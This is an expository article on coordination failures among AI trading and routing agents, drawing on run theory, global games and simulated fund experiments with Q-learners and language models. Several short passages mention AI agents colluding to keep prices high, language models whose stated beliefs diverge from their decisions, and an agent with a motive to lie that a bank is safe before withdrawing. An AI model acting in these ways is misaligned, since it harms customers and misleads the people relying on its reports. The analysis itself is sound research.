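# Coordination failures among autonomous AI agents in markets and platforms

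## Coordination failure and the three ways expectations go wrong

A coordination failure is an outcome that leaves a group of agents worse off than they could have been if their expectations about each other had been compatible. Economists developed the idea for firms, workers and investors, but it also applies to computer programs. Programs now trade securities, reorder stock, plan delivery routes and recommend products, and in each of these jobs one program's results depend on what the others do.

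A mutual fund, which pools investors' money and lets them sell their shares back to it, gives a compact example. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, took a standard model of such a fund and put AI agents in the place of the investors. The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them may sell back early, or "redeem". Redeeming pays 1. To raise that money the fund has to liquidate 1.25 worth of assets, and the loss falls on the investors who stay. What they get also depends on the fundamentals, meaning the facts that set the fund's worth apart from what investors believe about each other. The model puts these into one number, θ, between 0 and 1. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

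(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ.

When θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems and 0.79 if all 29 of the other active investors do. The break-even point is 20 redemptions, so an investor that expects fewer should stay and one that expects more should redeem. An investor cannot tell from the fund's accounts which expectation is right.

Here, an agent is a program that chooses actions on someone's behalf without approval of each step. It may be a fixed rule, such as one that sells when a price falls below a set level, or a learning algorithm. Economists often use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. An agent may also be a large language model (LLM) that decides by generating text from instructions and context, often with written reasoning. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*,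 Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to reserve the word for more autonomous, goal-directed systems, though they acknowledge that the boundary is unclear. The broader definition is better for studying coordination because a simple rule that sells into a falling market affects other sellers as much as a sophisticated one does.

### Complements and substitutes

An equilibrium is a set of actions in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. At θ = 0.6 the fund has two of them, as one investor's payoffs show:

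| | None of the other 29 redeem | All of the other 29 redeem |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| Redeem | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each investor does best by doing what the others do. Compared with staying, redeeming costs an investor 0.20 when the others stay and earns it 0.21 when they redeem. Actions that pay more, relative to the alternative, when others also take them are called strategic complements.

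Now suppose that two delivery vans, each with its own routing agent, have to cross a town at the same moment. These are the minutes one van needs:

| | Other van takes the side road | Other van takes the main road |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 40 |
| Side road | 30 | 30 |

Here the main road is worth less when the other van takes it, so the actions are strategic substitutes. There are again two equilibria, but in each, one van takes the main road and the other does not.

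The terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, which studies how a firm's move in one market changes its competitors' strategies in another. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, by Cooper and John (1988), applied them to whole economies. An agent's payoff is V(y, z), where y is its own action and z is the action of everyone else. With complements, the cross-derivative V₁₂ is positive, so the agent gains more from doing more when the others do more. With substitutes, V₁₂ is negative. Cooper and John distinguish this from a spillover, V₂, which is the effect of the others' actions on the agent's payoff. Redemptions in the fund hurt whoever stays, which is a spillover, and also make staying less attractive, which is the complementarity. Complementarity makes a second equilibrium possible,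 and spillovers make an equilibrium inefficient.

Cooper and John use "coordination failure" only for a group stuck in one equilibrium when a better one exists. That definition is a little narrow for AI agents, which can also fail to coordinate by taking clashing actions that are not an equilibrium.

### Mismatched, self-fulfilling and self-defeating expectations

The simplest coordination failure comes from mismatched expectations, where agents expect different things of each other and their actions do not fit together as a result. Suppose 15 of the fund's active investors expect calm and stay, while the other 15 expect a rush and redeem. Those who redeem get 1.00 and those who stay get 1.07, when all of them could have had 1.20.

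Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian practice of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experimenters created this conflict deliberately, so the 77.5% failure rate doesn't estimate what would happen on real roads. The models failed together because each had learned a good convention that conflicted with the other's.

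When several equilibria are equally good, people often get by with a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone for reasons the payoffs do not contain. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 would match one time in a hundred if they chose at random, yet many settle on 1, 50 or 100. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on puzzles of this sort, using 28 questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. Their measure is the chance that two randomly drawn players chose the same answer. (It is a demanding one. If seven out of ten players choose one of two options and three choose the other, the index is 0.53, barely better than tossing coins.)

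The models often matched or beat the human players. Their lead was widest when they were told to pick an answer and narrowed when they were told to coordinate. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where models tended to choose whatever option was structurally central. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option in the list, even though the experimenters had shuffled it. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better and brought the models level with people or above them. Using models from one family also did this, but that kind of similarity, called monoculture when it spreads across a market, does not help two vans that need to take different roads.

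A self-fulfilling expectation comes true because agents act on it, and a different expectation would also have come true if they had held that one instead. If all 30 active investors expect a rush to redeem, they all redeem, and each collects 1.00 instead of 1.20. An investor that stayed in alone would have received 0.79. The theory of bank runs describes the same structure. This failure is hard to detect because the agents would pass any test of predictive accuracy, just as they would if they had all expected calm and reached the good outcome.

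With substitutes, coordination fails because agents hold the same expectation. Suppose both vans use the same traffic forecast. If it predicts a clear main road, both take the main road and need 40 minutes. If it predicts a jam, both take the side road and leave the main road empty. Either way the expectation is self-defeating, because the agents make it false by acting on it. A probability is the only forecast the two vans can share without making it false. If each randomly takes the main road half the time, each averages 30 minutes, which is no better than always using the side road. The El Farol problem extends this to a crowd deciding whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only when enough people stay at home.

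### Conflict, collusion and plain mistakes

Agents also fail in ways that have little to do with expectations. Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same goal. In conflict, their goals differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation that a system's designers did not want, such as sellers jointly keeping prices high.

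This division is based on what agents want, so it does not exactly match one based on what they expect. On a strict reading the two vans are in conflict, since each would like the main road to itself. But Hammond and colleagues allow for miscoordination where agents share many of their interests but not all, and most market cases are of this kind. A more practical test is whether the better outcome could last if every agent had a correct forecast of the others and kept its own goals. It could last in the fund, because an investor that correctly expects everyone to stay will stay, and it could also last for the vans.

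When several agents fish the same lake, one that correctly expects the others to hold back still gains by taking more. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 15 language models managed such shared resources (a fishery, a pasture, industrial pollution). Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Fixing this requires changing the agents' incentives rather than improving their forecasts.

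Colluding agents have expectations that fit together very well. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, margins in duopolies rose by 28%, according to research that Hammond and colleagues summarise. The stations benefited at their customers' expense.

A shared factual mistake is easier to confuse with a coordination failure, because it can also send every agent the same way at once. If thirty agents misread the same earnings figure and sell, each would have sold even if it were alone in the market. Anand and colleagues tested for this by running a single active investor. Both the Q-learner and the language model switched from redeeming to staying at around θ = 0.5, the point at which the fundamentals alone make staying worthwhile. Redemptions by a group of the same agents at θ = 0.6 therefore need an explanation other than a shared factual mistake.

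### The feedback line

A single equation covers much of this ground. Let e be the agents' average expectation of some quantity, such as a price, and let x be the outcome:

x = a + b·e

The slope b measures how strongly expectations affect the outcome. If x is the agents' average action, a positive b means their actions are complements and a negative b means they are substitutes. An expectation comes true when x = e, which happens at e = a/(1 − b). In the table below, this fixed point is always 60. The agents first expect 70, and after that they expect the most recent outcome.

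| b | a | Starting expectation | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 70 | 65 | 62.5 |
| −0.5 | 90 | 70 | 55 | 62.5 |
| −1.5 | 150 | 70 | 45 | 82.5 |

Each round multiplies the outcome's distance from 60 by b. When b is 0.5, the outcome approaches 60 from one side. When b is −0.5, it alternates between above and below 60 but still converges on it. When b is −1.5, it also alternates, but lands farther from 60 each round.

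The gap between expectation and outcome is (1 − b) times the distance from the fixed point, so in the first round the agents are off by 5, 15 and 25. As b approaches 1, the gap shrinks toward zero and the agents have almost no reason to revise their forecast.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2007) tested this on people in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*. Hommes (2013) gives the details in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*. Six participants forecast a price whose fixed point was 60, and the slope was +20/21 in one treatment and −20/21 in the other. With the positive slope, participants agreed within two or three periods on a price of about 30, far below the fixed point. But an average forecast of 30 produces a price of 31.4, so the error was too small to teach them much, and the price kept wandering. With the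 negative slope, the same forecast would produce a price of 88.6. Participants in that treatment disagreed for about ten periods and then settled on 60.

The naive rule in the table would have done worse, since at −20/21 it removes only about 5% of the distance per round. Hommes attributes the difference to the lasting disagreement between forecasts and to adaptive forecasting, which moves an expectation only part of the way towards the last outcome. Adaptive forecasting can work even in the explosive case. At b = −1.5, agents that expected 70 and saw 45 land exactly on 60 if they close 40% of the gap.

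A straight-line response cannot produce two separate self-fulfilling outcomes, because it can cross the line x = e only once. (If the two lines coincide, every expectation comes true.) Several separate outcomes require a response that bends. In the fund at θ = 0.6, expected redemptions below 20 lead to none and expected redemptions above 20 lead to all 30, so the response is a step that meets x = e at both ends. Cooper and John give a general condition that is necessary but not sufficient for several outcomes. The response curve must somewhere have a slope of at least 1, meaning that an agent answers a change in the others' actions at least one for one. Weaker complements still amplify shocks. Raising a by 1 moves the fixed point by 1/(1 − b), which is 2 when b is 0.5 and only two thirds when b is −0.5.

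Mismatched expectations also do not show up in the equation, because it contains only the average expectation. If half of the agents expect 40 and half expect 80, the average is 60, just as it would be if they all expected 60.

### Whether a program has expectations

The term "expectation" needs some justification when the agent is a few lines of code. A fixed rule that sells after a 5% fall contains no forecast and only trades like an investor who expects the fall to continue. Its expectation is implied, meaning that an observer infers it from the rule's behaviour. This expectation stays the same however often it turns out wrong, because the rule is fixed.

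A Q-learner is a more interesting case. In the fund experiment it sees a coarse reading of the fundamentals and keeps two numbers for each reading, Q(stay) and Q(redeem). After each round it updates the number for the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff received

Anand and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.1 and ran 500,000 rounds. Early on, the agent acts mostly at random to explore, and it does so less as training proceeds. The formula has no term for other investors, who are treated as part of the environment, but their behaviour still affects the agent's estimates through the payoffs. Suppose Q(stay) is 1.20 when θ is 0.6, and everyone else starts redeeming. Each round of staying now pays 0.79 and lowers the estimate, which after seven such rounds is below the 1.00 that redeeming pays. The agent then switches to redeeming, much as if it had come to expect a run.

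The estimate can even be converted into a number of redemptions, since a Q(stay) of 1.10 is what staying would pay if 12 or 13 others redeemed. An observer learns far less from actions alone. If an investor stays at θ = 0.6, the observer can conclude only that it acts as if fewer than 20 will redeem. Anand and colleagues found that their Q-learners switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.56. A person would switch at the same point if they thought every other investor was equally likely to redeem or stay. That belief describes where the threshold lies, but the algorithm does not hold it, and it would be false after training, when the other investors all do the same thing.

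LLM agents can state an expectation in words. In the same experiment, each investor was a separate call to DeepSeek's R1 model, with a prompt that set out the payoffs and asked for one word, "redeem" or "stay". The model reasoned in writing before it answered, and a second model extracted the investor's expectations of the others from that reasoning. Anand and colleagues preferred this to asking the investor directly, because the answer might be a justification made up after the fact. The prompt offered no focal point, and where both equilibria were possible, identical prompts led to different beliefs about the other investors, each internally consistent.

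Such statements may not reflect the beliefs behind a model's decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this without needing to know what the model wants. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. If the model acts on the probability it states, its decision should add no information about the truth beyond that probability, and its choices should shift systematically as the probability changes. On medical diagnosis tasks, the models' decisions contained information that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. However, these tasks involved forecasts about patients, not about other agents that are also making forecasts.

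The evidence from games and markets is mixed on whether models act on their expectations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares a model's moves with the best reply to its own internal belief about the opponent, and finds that the chance of choosing that reply depends partly on whether the action is labeled "A" or "B". Writing the belief into the prompt reduces this bias but does not remove it. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which places LLM traders in a simulated asset market, reports a close link between what the agents expect and what they trade. Perhaps a forecast is easier for a model to act on once it is written out. Other agents in a market respond to orders and prices and never see the reasoning, so when an agent's stated expectation differs from the one its trades imply, the implied one affects the outcome.

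## Self-fulfilling expectations and the theory of runs

Economists developed the theory of self-fulfilling expectations largely by studying banks. A bank makes long-term loans with money that its depositors can withdraw at any time. This works only while most depositors don't withdraw. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents a model in which a sound bank can fail just because its depositors expect it to.

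In the model, each depositor puts in 1 unit. The bank invests the money in a project that returns R > 1 per unit after two periods, or only 1 if the bank stops it after one period. Some depositors learn after the first period that they need their money then. The bank insures them against this risk by paying anyone who withdraws early a bit more than 1, in order of arrival, until the bank runs out of money.

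Suppose there are 100 depositors, R is 1.5, early withdrawal pays 1.20 and 25 people need their money early. The bank pays out 30, the other 70 grows to 105, and each of the 75 patient depositors gets 1.40, which is more than they would get by withdrawing early. But if all 100 try to withdraw, the bank has enough for only the first 83, and a depositor who waits gets nothing. A patient depositor who expects a run should therefore join it. The bank could prevent runs by paying only 1 for early withdrawals, but then depositors would do just as well owning the project directly.

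Diamond and Dybvig do not specify what triggers a run. The shift in expectations "could depend on almost anything", such as a bad earnings report or a run at another bank. People will still deposit if they think a run is unlikely enough. The model therefore explains how a run is possible, but it can't be used to work out how likely one is.

### The redemption game

Anand and colleagues placed their AI investors in a simplified version of the mutual fund modelled by Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010) in *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility*. A fund doesn't promise its investors a fixed amount, so it is less obvious why they would run. In the period that Chen and colleagues studied, most American funds took redemption orders until just before 4 p.m. and paid that day's closing value. They usually learned the total redemptions only the next day and sold assets after that, so the selling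 costs fell on the investors who stayed, which gave each investor a reason to leave before the others.

In general form, with N investors of whom A are active, a redeemer gets R₁, the current value of a share. If W investors redeem, a stayer gets

R₁ · Rθ · (N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W).

As before, θ is the fundamentals. R scales the fund's return, and λ is the cost of selling assets early, which was 0.25 in the 50-investor fund. Take ten investors, five of them active, with λ = 0.5 and R = 2. One active investor then faces these payoffs from staying, as multiples of R₁:

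| Other investors who redeem | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at θ = 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Staying at θ = 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Redeeming always pays 1.00. When θ is below 0.5, staying pays less than that even if nobody else redeems, so everyone redeems. When θ is above 0.75, staying pays more than 1.00 even if the other four redeem, so everyone stays. Between 0.5 and 0.75, each investor should do what it expects the others to do, so expecting everyone to redeem and expecting everyone to stay are both self-fulfilling.

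The middle range is narrower for an ordinary stock fund than in the example. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the trading forced by withdrawals costs about 2.2% of the amount traded. With λ at 0.022, the range shrinks to between 0.50 and about 0.507, so a self-fulfilling run is possible only when staying would have earned less than about 1.5%. Funds that hold assets such as emerging-market shares are more exposed. Chen and colleagues think investors in these funds could reasonably fear losing 1% or more in a month solely because others redeem.

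### How private signals select one outcome

As in Diamond and Dybvig's model, an observer can't tell from the payoffs which outcome to expect at θ = 0.6. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, made this point about currency crises. By most accounts, the Mexican peso had been vulnerable for perhaps a year before speculators brought it down, and Europe's system of linked exchange rates for at least two. If a theory's only claim is that an attack would have succeeded whenever speculators expected one, it can't explain the timing of these attacks.

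Morris and Shin traced the problem to the seemingly harmless assumption that everyone sees the fundamentals exactly, knows that everyone else does, and so on without end. They dropped this assumption and used a global game, a coordination game in which each agent sees a slightly different private signal of the fundamentals. The method comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993).

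Suppose each of the five active investors sees θ with an independent error of at most 0.01. An investor whose signal is 0.60 knows that θ is at least 0.59, well above the level at which redeeming is the only sensible choice. It also knows that nobody's signal is below 0.58, so everyone knows that θ is at least 0.57. But it can be sure only that everyone knows that everyone knows that θ is at least 0.55. Each further layer of knowledge lowers the bound by another 0.02, to 0.49 at the sixth layer, so although all five investors know that the fund is sound, this is not common knowledge.

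That small gap is enough to remove all but one equilibrium. An investor with a signal below 0.5 redeems whatever the others do. An investor whose signal is exactly 0.5 therefore knows that anyone with a lower signal will redeem, but not how many of the other four signals are lower. It can't tell whether its own error was high or low compared with the others', so the number of lower signals is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Averaged over those five cases, staying keeps 85.4% of its full value. The full value at θ = 0.5 is 1.00, so staying pays at most 0.85 and this investor redeems too.

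The investors now know that people with signals of 0.5 and a little above will redeem, and the same argument applies to someone with a slightly higher signal. It keeps working until the average payoff from staying reaches 1. A mirror-image argument starts at 0.75, where everyone with a higher signal stays, and works downwards. With small errors the two meet at

θ* = A / (R · Σ (N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W)), summed over W = 0, …, A − 1.

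In the example, the cutoff is 5 / (2 × 4.272), or about 0.585. Investors redeem if their signal is below the cutoff and stay if it is above. The formula also connects the chance of a run to quantities that a fund manager or regulator can observe. If λ is 0.25 instead of 0.5, for instance, the cutoff drops to about 0.539.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

At θ = 0.55, each agent receives 1.10 if all stay and 1.00 if all redeem. "All stay" is therefore the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning it is better for every agent. With private signals, however, the agents end up in the "all redeem" equilibrium.

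Van Damme and Carlsson showed that this pattern holds generally in games with two players and two actions. As the noise vanishes, the players end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game is the one whose action does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Morris and Shin (2000) give a simple case in *Global Games*. Investing yields θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while not investing yields 0. Both players gain from investing together whenever θ is above 0. But investing yields θ − ½ on average against an opponent who is equally likely to invest or not, so they invest only when θ is above ½ and miss the gains available when θ is between 0 and ½.

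With more than two players, "equally likely" is ambiguous. In the global game, every *number* of redeemers is treated as equally likely. An investor could instead assume that each of the four others tosses a coin, which makes two redemptions much more likely than none or four. Each extra redemption does more damage than the last, so the wider spread of outcomes in the global game makes staying look worse, and the cutoff is 0.585, compared with 0.578 under coin tosses. In the 50-investor fund, the cutoffs are 0.572 and 0.558, and the Q-learners that Anand and colleagues trained without private signals switched at 0.558.

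### Why a run at 0.55 is still a coordination failure

When θ is 0.55 and the errors are small, all five active investors see signals below 0.585 and redeem. Each gets 1.00 instead of 1.10. The fund sells 7.5 of its 10 in assets to pay them. The remaining 2.5 grows to 2.75, so the five passive investors get 0.55 each instead of 1.10. In total, the ten investors receive 7.75 instead of 11.

The run can still be called a coordination failure, even though the game with private signals has only one equilibrium and so doesn't meet Cooper and John's strict definition, which requires a better equilibrium to exist. The uniqueness result applies to rules for responding to every possible signal, and doesn't rule out a better outcome at this particular θ. If all five investors had used a cutoff of 0.52, they would all have stayed, and each would have been right to. But that cutoff isn't an equilibrium,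 because an investor who sees 0.52 expects only 0.89 from staying and redeems, which pushes the cutoff up again. The investors at 0.55 therefore lose money because of what might have happened at 0.52. Any of them would have stayed if it had been the only active investor, so the fund's own weakness can't explain the run.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a shift in expectations can start a run, and expectations can shift for any reason. In a global game, bad news sets off the run, but investors' fear that others will run makes it start at 0.585 instead of 0.5. A run that follows bad news is therefore poor evidence that the institution was unsound.

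Panic is hard to detect in market data because investors who react separately to the same bad news will also leave together. To address this, Chen and colleagues compared American stock funds from 1995 to 2005. If fear of other investors matters, bad performance should drive more money out of illiquid funds, whose assets are costly to sell, and they found that it did. The difference disappeared in funds held mostly by large investors, who have less reason to fear what others do because they control so much of the outcome. Chen and colleagues also checked whether poor returns simply last longer in illiquid funds, which would justify leaving anyway, and found no sign of it. The results are good evidence that investors respond to one another, but weaker evidence for the exact cutoff in the global-game model, because the study tests that model jointly with the assumption that investors have more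 reason to leave when others do.

### Cutoffs in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can control what each person knows. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups that all saw the same information with groups whose members saw private signals. People used cutoffs in both, and with private signals these were fairly close to the global-game solution. With common information, where the theory allows several outcomes, the cutoffs moved towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium, though the difference was small. Changing the payoffs shifted behaviour in the direction the theory predicts.

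How a pull towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium affects stability depends on which action is worth taking only if enough others take it too. In a currency attack, a speculator who attacks alone loses money, so the pull means more attacks. In the fund, staying is the action that depends on others doing the same, so the pull would mean fewer runs.

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, reports that participants in a later study by Kim and Palfrey reached the crisis outcome only 12% of the time when they all knew the payoffs, so people don't reliably choose the risky action that pays best if everyone chooses it. Yang also cites later work by Szkup and Trevino, whose participants used cutoffs that differed from the predicted ones. Their cutoffs did not rise as the signals became more accurate, although the theory predicts that they should.

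*An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) helps explain why the theory works as well as it does. When all players face the same payoffs, the global-game solution is also the best reply to a simple belief that the share of other players choosing a given action is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Heinemann gave players different payoffs so that the two predictions would differ, and the simple belief predicted individual choices better than the global-game solution. People probably get near the cutoff by roughly guessing what others will do, without following the theory's long chain of reasoning.

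### Sunspots

A sunspot, in economics, is a signal that doesn't affect anyone's payoff but that agents coordinate on anyway. Suppose everyone knows that θ is 0.6, and each investor believes that the others redeem on days when a harmless phrase appears in the news. This shared belief makes it right for each investor to redeem on those days and stay on others, so the phrase becomes a good predictor of runs.

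Private signals should prevent this. Heinemann and Illing (2000) proved in *Speculative Attacks* that the currency game keeps its single equilibrium even if speculators can see sunspots. In the fund, an investor with a signal of 0.6 would stay regardless of the news.

In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) gave participants in a coordination game random signals unrelated to the payoffs. When the signals were public and easy to notice, people began coordinating on them without any prompting. They sometimes did so even when the signals were private but highly correlated, although following such signals was not an equilibrium. Yang's simulated Q-learning currency traders also sometimes coordinated on irrelevant noise. For AI agents, private but correlated signals may be the greater concern, since two programs that read overlapping news feeds receive signals of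 this kind.

### Whether the premises hold for AI agents

The argument for a single cutoff assumes that the agents' rationality is common knowledge, that the errors in their signals are independent, and that the agents all move at once.

The reasoning requires a lot of common knowledge. If errors are at most 0.01, two signals can differ by at most 0.02, so each round of elimination can move the boundary by no more than that. Getting from 0.5 up to 0.585 takes at least five rounds, and getting from 0.75 down to 0.585 takes at least nine. In each round, an investor has to trust that the others have followed all the earlier ones. More accurate signals make this harder because the steps get smaller. A Q-learner can't do any of this reasoning, and Yang's traders started out without knowing the payoffs or even how many other traders there were.

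Morris and Shin's reply doesn't require sophisticated agents. An agent can estimate θ from its signal, assume that every number of others is equally likely to act, and choose the best action on that basis. It then behaves as the equilibrium prescribes, even though the assumption is usually false. This reply supports the prediction only for agents that make that assumption. A program that plans for the worst case will redeem at any θ below 0.75, and one that assumes the others will stay will itself stay at any θ above 0.5. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained programs adopt a cutoff near 0.585, and different programs in the same market needn't share a cutoff.

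The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful for AI agents. If all five investors run the same model on the same data and know it, each knows what the others have seen and is no longer uncertain about its rank, so both outcomes are possible again anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75. Market prices can have a similar effect even when the models differ. Uniqueness depends on how precise private signals are relative to public ones, and a price is a public signal that the traders produce. Morris and Shin (2007) list this among the main criticisms of the theory in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*.

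If the five programs have the same error but treat it as independent, they will still use the 0.585 cutoff, and either all of them will redeem or none will. When θ is exactly at the cutoff, all five redeem in about 1 of 32 cases if their errors are independent, but in half of cases if they share the same error.

One agent that knowingly controls several accounts resembles the large investors in the study by Chen and colleagues. At θ = 0.55, an agent with four of the five active accounts gets at least 1.04 per share by staying, whatever the fifth investor does. It therefore stays, and so does the fifth investor if it works this out. Four separate copies of the same program do not have this guarantee unless each one takes the others into account.

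The assumption of simultaneous moves fits a mutual fund reasonably well. Everyone who redeems on a given day gets the same price, and nobody sees the other orders, so a program gains nothing by being a millisecond faster. In Diamond and Dybvig's bank, a depositor's payment depends on its place in the queue, so a faster program has an advantage.

In many markets, agents can watch each other act, which can prevent a run or spread one. Suppose the five investors know that θ is 0.55 and decide one after another in full view. If the first four have stayed, the last one will too. The fourth can foresee this and stays, and the same reasoning applies back to the first, so all five stay. If one investor redeems by mistake, staying still pays 1.04, so the others should stay. After two mistakes, staying pays 0.96 and the rest should leave. When signals are private, each redemption also looks like bad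 news about θ, which makes later investors more likely to redeem too.

Agents that can exchange messages before acting can also avoid a coordination failure, but only if they have no reason to lie. Morris and Shin consider two players who can announce their signals before deciding whether to invest. Honest announcements can produce the efficient outcome, unless a player who plans not to invest would still gain from persuading the other to invest. In the fund, a redeemer gets R₁ whatever the others do and so has nothing to gain from false reassurance. In the bank, a depositor who is about to withdraw benefits if others stay out of the queue, so an agent told to maximise its owner's return would have a motive to call the bank safe before withdrawing.

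## AI agents in simulated runs and currency attacks

The theory of runs can't predict what a trained program will do when staying and leaving are both self-fulfilling. Anand and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out, using the 50-investor fund. They ran the game at 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1, with either Q-learners or copies of the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 as the active investors. The Q-learners trained from scratch 25 times. The language models had no training in the game and each made one decision, and the researchers repeated this exercise three times.

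In this fund, redeeming is best when θ is below 0.5 and staying is best when it is above 0.77, whatever the other investors do. Both kinds of agent got these easy cases right in the basic game. Anand and colleagues then changed the game in two ways. The first change added default risk, so that the fund earned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of 2θ for certain. The average return is the same, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before. The second hid θ and gave each investor a private signal of it, with an error of at most 0.01 in one version and 0.05 in another.

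| Version of the game | Q-learners | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default risk | All redeem below 0.558, all stay above it | Split between redeeming and staying in the middle range |
| θ known, default risk | Redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| Signals within 0.01 | Switch near the predicted cutoff of 0.572 | Switch near the predicted cutoff |
| Signals within 0.05 | Redeem more than predicted | Close to the prediction |

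### Why default risk drives Q-learners out

At θ = 0.8, staying earns more on average than redeeming even if everyone else leaves, but the Q-learners still left when there was default risk. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the researchers said this surprised them most because, mathematically, the added uncertainty shouldn't matter.

The cause is how a Q-learner updates its estimates. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2.00 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so Q(stay) hovers around 1.60, while redeeming always pays 1.00. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts Q(stay) by 10%, and five defaults in a row take it from 1.60 to 0.94. The chance of this in any given five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but over training this long it will probably happen at some point.

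The investor now redeems and stops learning about staying, because the formula updates only the action it took. It will try staying again only when it explores, and its share of random choices falls from 37% after 100,000 rounds to less than 1% by the end of the 500,000. The same defaults have hit everyone else who stayed, so many of them have redeemed too. If all 29 others redeem, a successful round of staying pays 1.31 instead of 2.00. One success raises the investor's estimate for staying from 0.94 to 0.98, but it needs a second before it chooses to stay again, and a single default then cancels both gains.

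Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect. The term comes from Denrell and March (2001), who took it from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. A Q-learner soon gets evidence when staying is a mistake, but if it wrongly redeems, it never collects the evidence that would correct the error.

Further experiments support this explanation. Anand and colleagues had the fund pay 0.75 instead of nothing after a default, and lowered the payoff from success to keep the average the same. The switching point fell by about 0.2, to below 0.77. (In the example above, five defaults in a row would then leave Q(stay) at 1.25.) Slower learning only postponed the problem. In another version, the fund could run out of money and turn away late redeemers. This made redeeming risky too, but the switching point rose to about 0.95. In a full run, an investor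 who stays is certain to get nothing, while a redeemer loses out only if it is late in the queue.

It's less clear how much of this is a coordination failure. Above 0.77, an investor who correctly forecast what the others would do would stay, so the Q-learners there are misjudging the fund, not each other. Other investors' redemptions make the mistake harder to unlearn, but a lone Q-learner would probably make it too. Anand and colleagues ran their single-investor check only without default risk, so their results don't separate the two effects.

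The result also depends on whether the program explores at a constant rate. A program that did so would keep sampling the option it had come to avoid, and its estimates would be more accurate. Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because exploration is costly. That is true when a program explores with real money, but a firm that trains its program in a simulator pays only for the computing.

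### Why identical models disagree

The language models ignored default risk because they calculated average payoffs from the prompt and never experienced a default. They had difficulty in the middle range of θ. At θ = 0.55, staying beats redeeming as long as no more than 13 others redeem. The models could calculate this break-even number. In the default-risk version, they gave an average of 13.6 in their written reasoning, compared with 13.3 from the formula, and at θ = 0.6 every model got the correct answer of 20. But they disagreed about whether the number of others redeeming would exceed the break-even number.

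Some models stayed, on the reasoning that everyone would see the better outcome and choose it. Others redeemed, on the assumption that the group would play safe. A third group had no basis for predicting either and treated each investor as equally likely to stay or redeem. Under that assumption the most likely number of redemptions is 14 or 15, slightly too many for staying to be worthwhile, so these models also redeemed. The rest made no assumption about the other investors and looked at the worst case, in which staying pays 0.72. As θ rises, more of the models predict the good outcome, and above 0.558 staying is the better choice even if each investor is equally likely to stay or redeem.

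Anand and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which minimizes the randomness in the choice of each word. Copies of one model with the same prompt still differed because separate calls to a model vary by tiny numerical amounts. When two lines of argument are about equally likely, such a variation can determine which one the model starts on, and the rest of the reasoning follows from there.

The disagreement is therefore not a reliable safeguard against a full run. If a provider removed the numerical differences between calls, all 30 copies would presumably follow the same argument, and the fund would lose either all of them or none.

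In the ECB working paper's summary, Anand and colleagues write that language models, unlike human investors, don't naturally share conventions that would help them coordinate. But the experiment had no human investors for comparison, and Aharon and colleagues found that models often match people at picking a common answer when the options have distinguishing features. The fund game offers only "redeem" and "stay", with a good argument for each.

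A second model received each investor's original prompt, written reasoning and final decision. It was asked to identify the one belief about the other investors that determined the decision, the justification for that belief, and a passage that showed it. Another prompt, which included a list of standard categories, was then used to sort the 30 results into a few groups.

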